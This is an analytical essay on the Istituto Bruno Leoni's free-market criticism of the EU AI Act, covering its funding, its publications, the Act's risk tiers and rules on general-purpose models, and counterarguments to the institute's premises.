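# The Istituto Bruno Leoni's criticism of the EU AI Act

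## The institute, the law and what the institute has published

The Istituto Bruno Leoni (IBL) is an Italian free-market think tank with offices in Turin and Milan. Its researchers argue that the European Union regulated artificial intelligence too early and too heavily in the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), its general law on the technology. Their background is in competition law and the economics of regulation. Their criticism of the AI Act developed from their earlier arguments about online platforms such as Google, Amazon and Facebook, which are the subject of much of their work on digital policy.

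### The institute

Three libertarian scholars, Carlo Lottieri, Alberto Mingardi and Carlo Stagnaro, started IBL in 2003, and it became a legal association in 2004. Mingardi is its director general. EconLog (2013), an American economics blog where he became a guest writer, lists the history of economic thought, antitrust and health care among his interests. Stagnaro, the research director, trained as an environmental engineer, took a doctorate in economics and once headed the technical staff of Italy's minister of economic development. Franco Debenedetti is president. Serena Sileoni, who edited the 2024 book with Stagnaro, is a professor of constitutional law in Naples and an honorary fellow of IBL.

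The institute is named after Bruno Leoni (1913–1967), a lawyer and philosopher of law who taught at the University of Pavia and was president of the Mont Pelerin Society, an international group of classical liberals. His best-known book, *Freedom and the Law*, is based on his lectures at Claremont College in California. It was published in the United States in 1961 and, according to Econlib, in Italy only in 1995.

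Leoni distrusted legislation. He compared a legal system built on statutes to a centrally planned economy, because in both a handful of people decide for everyone while knowing far less than the people they decide for. He preferred law that judges and jurists work out case by case. He also distinguished two kinds of legal "certainty", precise wording and stability over time. A precisely worded statute can still leave people unable to plan, because a legislature can replace it at any time. Leoni thought case law was vaguer at any given moment but steadier over decades, and on this view a long statute on a new technology is close to the worst case.

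In a question-and-answer document about itself, Istituto Bruno Leoni (2023) describes its mission as promoting "ideas for the free market" and names the Anglo-American think tanks as its model. By the end of 2021 it had published 349 short commentaries, 194 briefing papers and about 240 books and e-books under its own imprint, a large output for an institute with an income of €575,000 in 2020. According to the same document, its researchers speak for themselves and ended up holding opposite views on pandemic policy, so references to "IBL's position" on the AI Act need caution. The range of disagreement has limits, however, because IBL also presents a free-market approach as the one standard by which it judges policy.

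IBL belongs to EPICENTER, a network of European free-market think tanks that it helped found. The network republishes its members' work. For instance, EPICENTER's *Apple's EU Dilemma* is an English translation of an IBL article on platform regulation. It carries a notice that neither the network nor its members hold a corporate view.

Individuals, companies, associations and foundations fund the Istituto Bruno Leoni (IBL). It names those who sponsor a particular study or event, but gives only general information about the rest, such as the industries they work in. It defends this policy by citing freedom of association and the unfairness of making donors answer for ideas they may not share. It also suspects that people who ask for the names want to discredit its arguments without answering them. IBL denies that it lobbies or that donors steer its results, and says no single donor supplies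 a large part of its budget. Critics have mostly raised the issue in connection with climate policy, and IBL replies that energy companies provided 3.5 percent of its 2020 budget.

### The AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In *L'Unione europea e l'intelligenza artificiale*, a briefing from the regional council of Umbria, Carlone (2025) calls it the world's first complete legal framework for AI. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk their use creates, and the duties increase with the risk.

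The Act's top level covers the uses it bans. Nicoletta Rangone, a professor of administrative law in Rome, writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* that in schools, a system that infers pupils' emotions is illegal, while one that adapts lessons to pupils' results is legal but high-risk. High-risk systems form the second level and require most of the compliance work. La Stampa's *AI Act cambia le regole* reports on recruitment software, the example most employers will meet. Before selling such a system, a firm must manage its risks, document how it works, check the quality of its data and make sure a human can oversee it. This is ex ante regulation, which sets rules a firm must satisfy before it acts, rather than penalties after someone has shown harm. The third level imposes transparency duties, usually on chatbots, whose users must be told that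 they are talking to a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, falls into a residual level with almost no new duties.

This scheme is hard to apply to a large language model, which can grade essays, screen job applicants and write poems, and so has no single use to classify. Rangone points out that the EU designed the risk levels before generative AI became popular. The final law therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. Their developers must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act classes the most capable models as posing systemic risk, and their developers must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

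Fines are graded in the same way. A company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is €15 million or 3 percent for breaches of most other duties, including those on general-purpose models, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving the authorities false information. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures applies, at least outside the chapter on general-purpose models. This concession is relevant to the criticism that the Act weighs most on small firms, though it doesn't reduce what they spend on lawyers and paperwork.

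The Act's rules were set to start in stages. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were due on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts, were due a year later. La Repubblica's *AI Act, ecco le nuove regole* describes what did start on 2 August 2026, including the duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI.

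The high-risk duties did not start then. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its most consequential change for AI was to postpone these duties. *AI Act*, an article published by the Italian technology site BitMAT just before the August deadline, gives the new dates as December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into products. Because this is trade-press reporting, the exact days for compliance planning are best taken from the amending regulation.

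Rangone criticised the package while it was still a proposal, for reasons that have little to do with wanting more regulation. The package rewrote some thirty articles of the Act months before they applied, by a fast-track procedure without a full public consultation or impact assessment. Firms that had prepared on time had relied on dates that then moved. The proposal would also have dropped a registration requirement for systems that perform narrow preparatory tasks, though such tasks can include picking out which taxpayers to investigate. The late changes are awkward for admirers of Leoni, because if people need to be confident that the law will be the same in a few years, a late deregulatory amendment damages that confidence much as a new burden does. Admirers can fairly answer that the fault lies with whoever passed a statute that needed fixing, but that doesn't help firms that had already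 paid for an audit.

People outside IBL also complained early about the Act's quality, which one can do without sharing the institute's view of markets. In *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA*, a paper from the public-finance observatory of the Catholic University in Milan, Capacci, Galli and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that AI certainly needs some regulation. But they call the text long, tortuous and very hard to interpret, and closer to a law that delegates the real decisions to someone else than to a regulation that firms can apply.

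### The writings, 2022 to 2025

IBL's argument about digital rules took shape before the AI Act existed. In an April 2022 special report, *The implications of the Digital Markets Act for businesses, consumers and innovation*, Turillazzi and Stagnaro (2022) examined the EU's plan to place special duties on the largest online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Aina Turillazzi was then an intern at IBL and also worked for a non-profit called AI for People. The report's thesis, stated in its subtitle, is that nothing lasts forever, even the gatekeeper's market share. If competitors erode dominant firms' market share anyway, the case for regulating those firms in advance is weaker. The argument is not specific to AI, but Stagnaro applied the same suspicion of advance rules to the AI Act two years later.

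He did so with Sileoni in the preface to a book that IBL's publishing house brought out in November 2024. Sileoni and Stagnaro (2024), in *Le sfide delle politiche digitali in Europa* ("The challenges of digital policy in Europe"), ask whether the urge to regulate is one reason the EU produces so little innovation in AI and in digital technology generally. They object that the AI Act sets standards for a sector before it is clear what the sector can do. Five scholarly essays follow, on internet freedom, data protection, the abuse of economic dependence, the Digital Markets Act and the taxation of digital profits, and none of them has AI in its title. The second half of the book collects eleven contributions from politicians and others involved in digital policy, including members of both the governing parties and the opposition, and Guido Scorza, who at the time sat on the board of Italy's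 data protection authority. This range of contributors makes the volume less of a manifesto than its subtitle, "between hyper-regulation and innovation", might suggest.

Stagnaro and Năsulea (2025) edited *Digital Revival?*, a report for EPICENTER that appeared in February 2025, with contributors from think tanks and universities in France, Poland, Romania, Spain and Italy. The report argues that Europe lacks technology leaders because it lacks long-term savings and deep capital markets, and that it has also piled up regulation that discourages new products. Authors from other institutes wrote the chapter on AI, so its claims, including the compliance cost figures, are theirs, though Stagnaro, as an editor, thought the chapter worth publishing.

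The report's summary recommends rather mild changes to the AI Act, all of which a government that supports the Act could adopt. They are clearer definitions, a mechanism for updating the rules without rewriting the whole law, and more money and training for small firms in addition to the regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where firms can try out products before all the rules apply.

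*Un programma di mercato per la Commissione europea*, an Istituto Bruno Leoni special report dated 26 February 2025, calls for the new Commission to cut the EU's digital rules significantly and return to ordinary competition policy and consumer protection. It also warns that Europe could come to depend completely on AI models developed abroad. The call to return to ordinary law goes much further than the call to clarify the definitions, although the two documents came out in the same month. The report appears to be another EPICENTER network text that IBL published in Italian, so it is weaker evidence than the preface of what IBL's own researchers think.

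Only a small group of people writes these publications. Giuseppe Colangelo, a law professor at the University of Basilicata, contributed to the 2024 book and the EPICENTER report and wrote an IBL commentary in March 2025, all on platforms. The commentary, *Vivere pericolosamente* (Colangelo, 2025), discusses how the Digital Markets Act trades off competition against security.

### Meta's support for the 2024 book

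Meta, the owner of Facebook and a developer of general-purpose AI models, supported the book that contains the preface. The copyright page includes a line thanking the company for its support but gives no amount. Flavio Arzarello, a manager at Meta, wrote the book's introduction, which, at about eighteen pages, is nearly as long as the preface.

Meta has a direct interest in the subject. The AI Act puts duties on its models, and a fine of 3 percent of its turnover would run to billions of dollars. It also stood out among the big AI companies by refusing to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The arrangement is not unique, as another IBL paper, *La nuova disciplina dell'abuso di dipendenza economica* (Portonera 2024), acknowledges Amazon's support. That paper examines whether an Italian law on firms that depend on a powerful trading partner went too far with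 its presumption about firms that rely on large digital platforms.

None of this makes an argument in the preface false. Whether early rules suppress a market depends on evidence about rules and markets, which Meta's connection to IBL doesn't affect. Meta is also unlikely to have changed anyone's mind at the institute, since Stagnaro was already attacking advance regulation of platforms in 2022 and the institute had been suspicious of legislation since it was founded.

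IBL's defence is that no donor has ever pressed a researcher to change a conclusion. That could be true, but a company doesn't need to press a think tank that already agrees with it. It can pay for more of what the think tank would have said anyway, so the public hears that side more often and in better-produced volumes. This funding also affects which topics get a book and who writes the introduction. It is a reason to check claims about costs or harms against sources without a stake, particularly where a reader would otherwise have to take the author's word. Because IBL names only the sponsors of specific projects, an outsider cannot tell whether AI companies are also among its general donors.

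### Stagnaro against Musk

A year after the book, Stagnaro published an article that makes it harder to see IBL as a mouthpiece for American technology companies. The EU had fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, its law on online content, and Musk had responded with a series of posts calling for the abolition of the EU. In *Musk sbaglia bersaglio* ("Musk picks the wrong target"), published in the newspaper *Il Foglio* on 10 December 2025, Stagnaro (2025) agrees with Musk that many European rules hold back innovation and growth, but says Musk is wrong about everything else.

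He first defends the EU on economic grounds. The single market removed tariffs and opened up national monopolies in telecoms and energy. He cites work by the economist Basile Grassi on the ten countries that joined in 2004, which attributes about 32 percent of their growth in income per head to access to the European market. On free speech, he cites the Human Freedom Index of the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank with little sympathy for the EU. Nine EU members score better than the United States for freedom of expression. The United States comes 26th, and Hungary, which Musk often praises, comes 101st.

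Stagnaro's explanation of what went wrong draws on a paper by Luis Garicano, Bengt Holmström and Nicolas Petit. They argue that the EU took on more and more tasks while neglecting its original one, which was to stop member states from fragmenting the market. Infringement proceedings against governments fell by 75 percent in a decade. Stagnaro wants the EU to regulate fewer things and enforce the rules it has. He thinks Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, was describing the problem when he boasted that the EU was the first and only jurisdiction to regulate AI.

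The passage on the AI Act is short and unexpectedly favourable. Stagnaro writes that long debate and many compromises "fortunately" weakened the Act, and that EU digital laws were partly meant to prevent worse national ones. Italy still adopted its own AI law, with obligations he calls even more absurd and stringent than the European ones. He adds that national governments backed the EU's digital rules with enthusiasm, so abolishing the Union would leave regulation to the governments that wanted more of it. The European Parliament was also enthusiastic, passing the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, according to his preface.

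That is a good argument against Musk, but the examples don't all support it. Stagnaro says that Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT under national rules, but it acted in 2023 under the General Data Protection Regulation, which is EU law, so on his own terms this case counts against the EU. He cites the AI Act as a case in which the EU restrained its members, yet Italy legislated anyway. To show what governments do when the EU loosens its rules, he also cites the pandemic, when the EU suspended its limits on deficits and state aid and every government rushed to subsidise its own firms. But governments spend in emergencies, and it is hard to infer from this how they would regulate software in ordinary times.

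In the 2024 preface, Sileoni and Stagnaro compare the AI Act with a market left to develop under general law. The *Il Foglio* article instead compares it with up to twenty-seven national AI laws, and even a critic can see some merit in a single European law when that is the alternative.

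## The case against regulating AI before its market develops

Most of the preface to the 2024 book is about markets in general, and only a few paragraphs deal with AI. Sileoni and Stagnaro first explain how they think competition and innovation work, then treat the AI Act as one of the clearest examples of a law that ignores it. They say openly that they aren't neutral. Their argument has four premises:

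1. Competition normally needs no active help from the state. Anyone who proposes a rule must first prove that something distorts the market, then show that the remedy is adequate and proportionate.
2. Ex ante rules prescribe conduct in advance, so they fix in law whatever people knew about the technology when they wrote the rules.
3. The AI Act sets minimum standards for a sector that hasn't yet shown what it can do.
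4. Innovation takes large and risky investments. If the rules keep changing, investors face political risk on top of commercial risk, and some will take their projects elsewhere.

They conclude that Europe will increasingly be a market where inventions arrive from abroad, and not even all of them.

### Competition, safety and rights

Sileoni and Stagnaro take the first premise from competition policy and allow exceptions to it. They accept that ex ante rules on access may be necessary where rivals can't duplicate a network, such as the old telephone lines. Where firms collude, they want the competition authority to step in afterwards with fines or orders. They also cite the history of the European Commission, which pursued Microsoft while Apple and Google were growing, and later watched four big platforms while a company outside that group brought AI into people's homes.

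That is decent evidence that officials are bad at predicting who will dominate a digital market. But the AI Act's stated aims are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while encouraging people to use AI, and little of it concerns market power. If a recruitment program marks down women's applications, more competition among vendors won't necessarily fix this, because vendors sell to employers, not to the women who apply.

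Sileoni and Stagnaro accept that information gaps and consumer protection can justify rules, and ask legislators to weigh the benefits against the loss of competition. A job applicant who can't find out why software rejected her faces an obvious information gap. The first premise therefore supports weighing the AI Act's benefits against the loss of competition, which is reasonable but much weaker than ruling the Act out. The preface doesn't apply that test to any particular duty in the Act.

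Innocenzo Genna, a lawyer who specialises in regulation, disputes the premise even for competition in the same volume, edited by Sileoni and Stagnaro. He writes that the lack of early rules on data let some internet companies extract enormous benefits and become global giants. Antitrust authorities struggled to control them, which in his view created the need for ex ante rules. He adds that European telecoms companies did best around 2000, when governments regulated them heavily, and infers that there is no precise causal link between regulation and economic results. That inference is weaker than his point about antitrust, because the dot-com bubble inflated telecoms shares regardless of the rules.

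### Regulation as a tax

Sileoni and Stagnaro borrow the idea that regulation works like a tax from Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law. A rule that imposes a constraint or closes off an opportunity burdens somebody, even if no money goes to the treasury. One can therefore ask about a regulation, as about a tax, who ultimately bears the burden, whether the benefits are worth it, and whether legislators understand the regulation's effects.

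Posner's 1971 article, "Taxation by Regulation", addressed a narrower question: why regulated industries such as railways and telephone companies served some customers at a loss and charged others more to make up for it. He argued that regulation taxes one group to benefit another. The version in the preface mostly leaves out the benefit. But if the AI Act makes vendors of recruitment software check it for bias, the vendors and their customers pay, and people whom the software would have wrongly rejected gain. Whether that is a good trade depends on the size of the costs and benefits.

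As for who pays, the firm that spends the money often isn't the one that bears the cost. Take a cost that arises each time a customer uses the system, such as paying someone to review its decisions. In a competitive market, the share that buyers end up bearing is roughly

$$\frac{E_s}{E_s + E_d}$$

where $E_s$ measures how strongly supply responds to price and $E_d$ how strongly demand does. Employers with no good alternative to the software will pay most of it.

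Fixed costs work differently because they weigh more heavily on vendors with few customers. A hypothetical €100,000 documentation cost amounts to €10 per customer for a vendor with 10,000 customers, but €10,000 per customer for a vendor with ten. A large vendor can easily absorb the cost, while a small one may never launch, so some of the burden falls on people who would have bought its product. This is the best use of Posner's idea against the AI Act, but it concerns how the Act distributes costs, and cheaper procedures for small firms could answer much of it.

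### Regulating early and regulating late

Many critics outside IBL also say the law came too soon. Capacci and colleagues report that Roberto Cingolani, the head of the defence company Leonardo, told Italian deputies in February 2024 that the Act risked being a highway code written before there were cars or a road. In GIS Reports' *The AI Act*, Henrique Schneider asks readers to imagine the Continental Congress in 18th-century America trying to regulate all uses of electricity.

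These comparisons are exaggerated. The Act attaches most of its duties to particular uses of AI and leaves other uses almost unregulated, so a closer comparison would be a safety code for wiring in hospitals. Companies were also selling software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers well before the Act was adopted in 2024. Schneider's comparison is stronger against the rules on general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance.

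Some of the harms had already happened too. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, point to courts and regulators that had imposed sanctions over opaque AI systems in housing, credit, welfare and education. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights because it was opaque and disproportionately targeted poor communities. For uses like this, the third premise looks false, because legislators had seen enough of the technology to know what worried them. However, the court stopped SyRI under existing law, four years before the AI Act, so someone who prefers general law can count the case as a success. But a court can act only once somebody knows about a system and has the means to sue.

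The main reply to Sileoni and Stagnaro is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows yet which changes it needs. By the time the harm is visible, businesses and public offices have built their work around the technology, so waiting for the market to develop makes changes slower and more expensive.

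Eguiluz and colleagues use the dilemma to defend the AI Act, but alone it doesn't favour either side. Sileoni and Stagnaro worry about the same early ignorance it describes. The other half of the dilemma, the difficulty of changing a technology once it is established, matters more for some uses than others. An employer can drop a recruitment program in a few months, but a welfare agency that has reorganised its offices around an automated score will find it much harder to go back.

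The historical cases in the same paper are also mixed. Someone boarding a plane in the United States or Canada in 1959 faced a 1 in 25,000 risk of a fatal crash, compared with about 1 in 29 million in the United States and the EU in recent years. Eguiluz and colleagues credit safety regulation, including the 1958 American law creating a federal aviation agency. Better aircraft surely helped as well, and airlines had been flying passengers for decades by 1958, so the regulation came after the market, roughly as the preface recommends. Thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, is better evidence for acting early, though for a reason the paper doesn't give. American regulators had kept the drug off the market under a 1938 law that already required firms to show a medicine was safe before selling it.

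Deborah Bergamini, a deputy for the centre-right party Forza Italia, argues in the second half of Sileoni and Stagnaro's book that regulatory failure differs from market failure because it is hard to reverse. She calls the AI Act a law on a phenomenon that nobody yet understands. Genna's chapter provides a counterexample from telecoms, where the EU regulated eighteen markets in advance in 2003 but only two by 2020. Legislators and regulators can therefore withdraw such rules as competition grows, though here it took most of two decades.

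If anything, the dilemma is an argument for early rules that are easy to correct. According to Eguiluz and colleagues, Collingridge thought the problem was manageable and favoured governance that adjusts to new evidence.

### Whether the Act can adapt

The late addition of the chapter on general-purpose models is one strong piece of evidence for the second premise. The text was out of date before it became law, which suggests that legislators can't foresee much. Eleonora Faina, director of the Italian digital industry association Anitec-Assinform, says in Sileoni and Stagnaro's book that legislators drafted the chapter quickly and with less care than the rest.

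The final Act contains several provisions meant to deal with this. As adopted in 2024, they work as follows:

- Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list without a new law. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas that the list already covers, such as education or employment, and must be at least as risky as the uses already there. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk.
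- Article 6(3) exempts a system that is on the list but poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares the ground for a human assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people.
- Article 112 requires the Commission to check every year whether the high-risk list and the bans need changing, and to report on the Act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that.

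Capacci and colleagues mock an earlier draft of the exemption for saying, in effect, that everything on the list is high-risk except what isn't. This is a little unfair, since the final article names four situations in which the exemption can apply. But lawyers will have to argue over phrases such as "narrow procedural task", and a firm that wrongly relies on the exemption breaks the law.

Short of a new law, these powers also make it easier to expand the Act than to shrink it. The Commission must find a comparable risk to add a use, but to remove one it must show both that the significant risk has gone and that the removal won't lower the overall level of protection in the EU. Any change to the conditions of the exemption must also pass the protection test. This asymmetry fits Sileoni and Stagnaro's fear better than their claim that ex ante rules simply freeze.

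It also exposes a tension between their second and fourth premises. If legislators leave a rule alone, it reflects old knowledge, and if they keep updating it, investors can't rely on it. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, separates these problems. Many of the Act's duties are flexible standards. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce risks where they "reasonably" can, to an "acceptable" level, and what counts as reasonable will change with the technology. Meyers thinks investors can cope with this because the change is gradual and fairly predictable. He considers the power to reclassify a use more dangerous. A company might spend heavily on a product it expects to be low-risk, then see the Commission impose duties that destroy the business case. He wants the Commission to use this power cautiously and to say in advance how it will do so.

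Sileoni and Stagnaro could answer that general law avoids the tension, because a broad principle such as liability for negligence applies to new products without amendment. That is true, and close to what Bruno Leoni admired in case law. But firms need years of judgments to learn what a broad principle requires of a new technology, and until then investors have little more certainty than under the AI Act. The fourth premise is still the strongest of the four, because it doesn't depend on any view about markets and is supported by the postponement of the high-risk duties shortly before they were due to apply.

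### Definitions and risk levels

Diana Năsulea and William Hongsong Wang make a different criticism in the AI chapter of the report that Stagnaro and Christian Năsulea edited for EPICENTER. They say the EU needed to define AI by its inherent characteristics but only sorted applications into risk levels, which they take as a sign that it has a limited grasp of the technology. This argument and the comparison with electricity that follows it come almost word for word from Schneider's text for GIS Reports, which the chapter cites, so the two texts shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

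Article 3(1) defines an AI system by its characteristics, not by a list of cases, so the claim misdescribes the law. An AI system must be machine-based, operate with some degree of autonomy, and infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It may also adapt after deployment. The main criterion is inference, which is meant to separate AI from ordinary software that only follows rules its programmers wrote. It is fair to criticize the definition as too broad, since "varying levels of autonomy" excludes very little.

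The AI Act defines its high-risk category largely by listing cases. Năsulea and Wang object to defining things by cases and also call "high-risk" vague, but these criticisms are in tension because a list is more precise than a general test. An employer who buys software to rank applicants can find "recruitment" on the list. A general test, such as whether a system seriously threatens people's rights, would adapt better to new products, but that employer would find it much harder to know whether the software is covered.

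A list fits the details of individual cases badly. Meyers calls the categories crude and gives the example of AI that evaluates learning outcomes, all of which counts as high-risk even where it could help students a lot. But he expects high-risk uses to be a small minority of AI applications, which limits the damage.

Năsulea and Wang's own example is biometric identification, which they say may face the same strict standards in a controlled setting as in a public space. Suppose a factory that only staff can enter wants to use face recognition:

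- At the gate, each worker shows a badge and a camera checks that the face matches the photo on file. The Act treats this as verification and leaves it off the high-risk list.
- Inside, ceiling cameras recognise workers as they walk past. This is remote biometric identification, and it is high-risk even though the public never enters the building.
- In the town square, a private company runs the same kind of cameras. They are high-risk too, with the same list of duties as those inside the factory, though data protection law may well forbid the whole scheme.
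- In the same square, the police want to identify passers-by live. The Act bans this except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally requires a judge or an independent authority to approve it first.

The criticism is right about the ceiling cameras but wrong about the gate and the police. Even for the ceiling cameras, the same legal duties involve different work, because the firm has to manage the risks of its own setting. It is also not obvious that a closed workplace is safer than a public square, since workers can't avoid the factory floor without losing pay, while pedestrians can avoid the square.

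The chapter's last objection is more philosophical. The Act covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and Năsulea and Wang doubt that a law can turn such risks into concrete rules. They draw on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of risk, which they take from a 2024 article on the Act by Isabel Kusche. In Luhmann's theory, people call a possible harm a "risk" when they attribute it to their own decision and a "danger" when they attribute it to somebody else's, so risk isn't a quantity that experts find in the world. An employer who installs recruitment software takes a risk, while the applicant is exposed to a danger, and the two will judge the same program differently.

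Some harms to rights are partly measurable, even though harm to dignity has no agreed unit and can't be counted like plane crashes. An auditor can compare how often a program rejects men and women with similar qualifications. Courts also routinely weigh rights against other interests without a common unit. Luhmann's distinction applies to every law about risk, including the liability rules that a free-market critic would prefer, so it gives no special reason to object to the AI Act. If anything, it helps the Act's defenders, because it explains why legislators might not leave the judgement entirely to the party that makes the decision and gains from it.

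### The debate in the second half of the book

In the political contributions to Sileoni and Stagnaro's volume, Guido Scorza writes about data protection, Genna about telecoms, and Anna Ascani and Marco Bani of the centre-left Democratic Party about industrial policy. None of them discusses the AI Act.

In the preface, Sileoni and Stagnaro complain that European authorities often treat privacy almost as an absolute right. Scorza answers in his chapter that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) itself says the right isn't absolute and that authorities must balance it against others. He also argues that the regulation can't put European companies at a disadvantage, since it binds every company that operates in Europe. The same argument would apply to the AI Act, which has a similar reach. But shared rules can still put a European start-up at a disadvantage, because it usually makes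 its first sales under them, while an American competitor can grow at home before it has to comply. Scorza concedes that small firms struggle with the complexity of the GDPR and that national authorities apply it unevenly.

Ascani and Bani accept that Europe is behind, but they blame weak private investment and the lack of a common strategy. Their model is Airbus, which European governments created to challenge American manufacturers. Their position is among the furthest from IBL's in the book, yet they too ask for a clear and stable legal framework.

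Giulia Pastorella, a deputy for the centrist party Azione, lists the Act among the many overlapping laws that companies struggle to follow, and wants the Commission to tidy up and update old rules before writing new ones. Her more original complaint is about protectionism. She says the EU has been pushing foreigners, including Americans, out of influential positions in the European bodies that write technical standards, and that its choices in implementing the AI Act show this. This matters because, as Meyers explains, a firm that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act, so whoever writes the standards has a large say in what the law means in practice. He also wants these bodies to stay open to non-European firms. The preface doesn't mention this sort of exclusion, though one would expect free-market economists to object to it.

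Laura Aria, a board member of Italy's communications authority, defends the Act. She calls the fear that rules hold back innovation an old cliché, and says that regulation opened closed markets, gave investors certainty and made users more willing to trust new services. Her account fits AI less well than telecoms, where governments had monopolies to dismantle, because no state monopoly was keeping companies out of AI.

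The critics in this part of the book ask for less than the preface might suggest. Renato Loiero, an adviser to the prime minister on budget policy, complains that the Commission's impact assessments ignore the costs of complexity, and cites an estimate that a firm could learn its duties under the AI Act in three minutes. He still supports rules, provided they are shared and keep costs down for small firms. Stefano Candiani of the right-wing League attacks European over-regulation at length, then supports Germany's call for a pause in new digital laws and asks the authorities to apply the existing ones, including the AI Act, reasonably.

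## General-purpose models and the data that train them

In the AI chapter of the report that Stagnaro and Năsulea edited, Diana Năsulea and Wang argue that the AI Act works worst for general-purpose AI models. They contrast these models with a spam filter, which has only one job. A regulator can work out that when the filter fails, some junk gets through and some real mail disappears. But users keep finding new things to do with a model like the one behind ChatGPT, so Năsulea and Wang conclude that it is nearly impossible to assess all its risks or to write rules that anticipate every use. They borrow Schneider's comparison with the Continental Congress and electricity to make this point.

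The Istituto Bruno Leoni is right that nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model, but its comparison with electricity works only if the Act requires someone to list them. Governments eventually regulated electricity, with one set of rules for the companies that generate and carry it and another for appliances. The Act similarly has duties for particular uses, such as hiring, and separate duties for developers of the underlying model.

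### What model developers must do

Article 53 sets four duties for developers of every general-purpose model. They must document how they trained and tested the model, and the authorities can ask to see this documentation. They must give firms that build on the model enough information about its abilities and limits to meet their own duties. They also need a copyright policy that respects rights holders' opt-outs from data mining, and a summary of the training data that follows an official template.

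Developers who publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) under a free and open-source licence need not provide the documentation or the information for other firms, unless the model poses systemic risk. All four duties concern things developers have already done or know, so none requires them to forecast every use.

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to protect them against theft and tampering. Testing takes some foresight, because somebody has to decide which dangers to test for. The legal definition of systemic risk doesn't narrow the choice much, since it includes reasonably foreseeable harm to "the society as a whole".

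Still, testers can check a model for a danger without knowing how customers will use it. To find out whether it can break into a computer network, for example, they give it a practice network to attack. Incident reports are useful when something happens that nobody predicted, and Recital 111 of the Act says that a model's full capabilities may become clearer only after its release.

A better version of the electricity argument is that testers find only what they look for. An engineer can predict much of what a power supply will do to any appliance from its voltage, but no single measurement is as informative about a language model. Passing every test doesn't prove that a model is safe, but that is a poor reason not to test it.

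### The computing threshold

The Act uses computing power to decide which models get the extra duties. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common approximation for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens comes to about $9 \times 10^{24}$, just under the line. Meta's Llama 3.1, in its largest version, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes roughly $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, nearly four times the threshold, so publishing the weights of a model that size doesn't exempt its developer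 from the documentation duties.

Năsulea and Wang call the term "systemic risk" ambiguous. This is a fair criticism of the harms the term covers, but a company can fairly easily tell whether the computing threshold's presumption applies, because it plans its computing long before training ends. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, companies must notify the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it. They may also argue that their model is an exception.

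The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. As training methods improve, a smaller model can match an older and larger one, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse guide to capability. Sileoni and Stagnaro's worry about rules that preserve old knowledge applies here. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold and designate models below it, so keeping the rule current depends on the Commission acting in time.

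### Are language models high-risk?

Năsulea and Wang write that the Act classifies large language models as high-risk "under certain circumstances", although many of their uses are harmless, and that this may impose disproportionate costs on developers. This confuses two parts of the law. The high-risk rules in Chapter III apply to AI systems with particular uses, so a language model isn't high-risk by itself. The rules on general-purpose models are in Chapter V.

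Suppose one firm builds a program for ranking job applicants on a language model, and another builds a recipe app on the same model. The ranking program is normally high-risk, and the firm that built it has to meet the duties that follow, but this doesn't make the recipe app or other harmless uses of the model high-risk. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes a general chatbot to rank applicants can also take on the duties of a provider. These duties will indirectly affect the model's developer to some extent, because customers will ask it for documents.

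Parts of the chapter also seem to describe a draft of the law. Năsulea and Wang place the rules on general-purpose models in "Title VIII-A", but these are in Chapter V of the adopted text. They put the lowest tier of fines at 1.5 percent of revenue, but the final figure is 1 percent.

### Late and theoretical risks

The chapter also objects that systemic risk was a late addition. Năsulea and Wang add that critics say such measures confuse theoretical risks with practical applications and could delay useful technology in healthcare.

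The category of general-purpose models was added late. The Commission's 2021 proposal didn't contain it, and negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch. But this is an odd complaint from opponents of early regulation, because legislators added these rules after seeing the product. The healthcare example also fits poorly, because Article 55 binds the developers of the most capable models, while a company selling a diagnostic tool mostly has to follow the rules on medical devices and high-risk systems. Article 55 would harm the tool only if its duties delayed the model the tool is built on.

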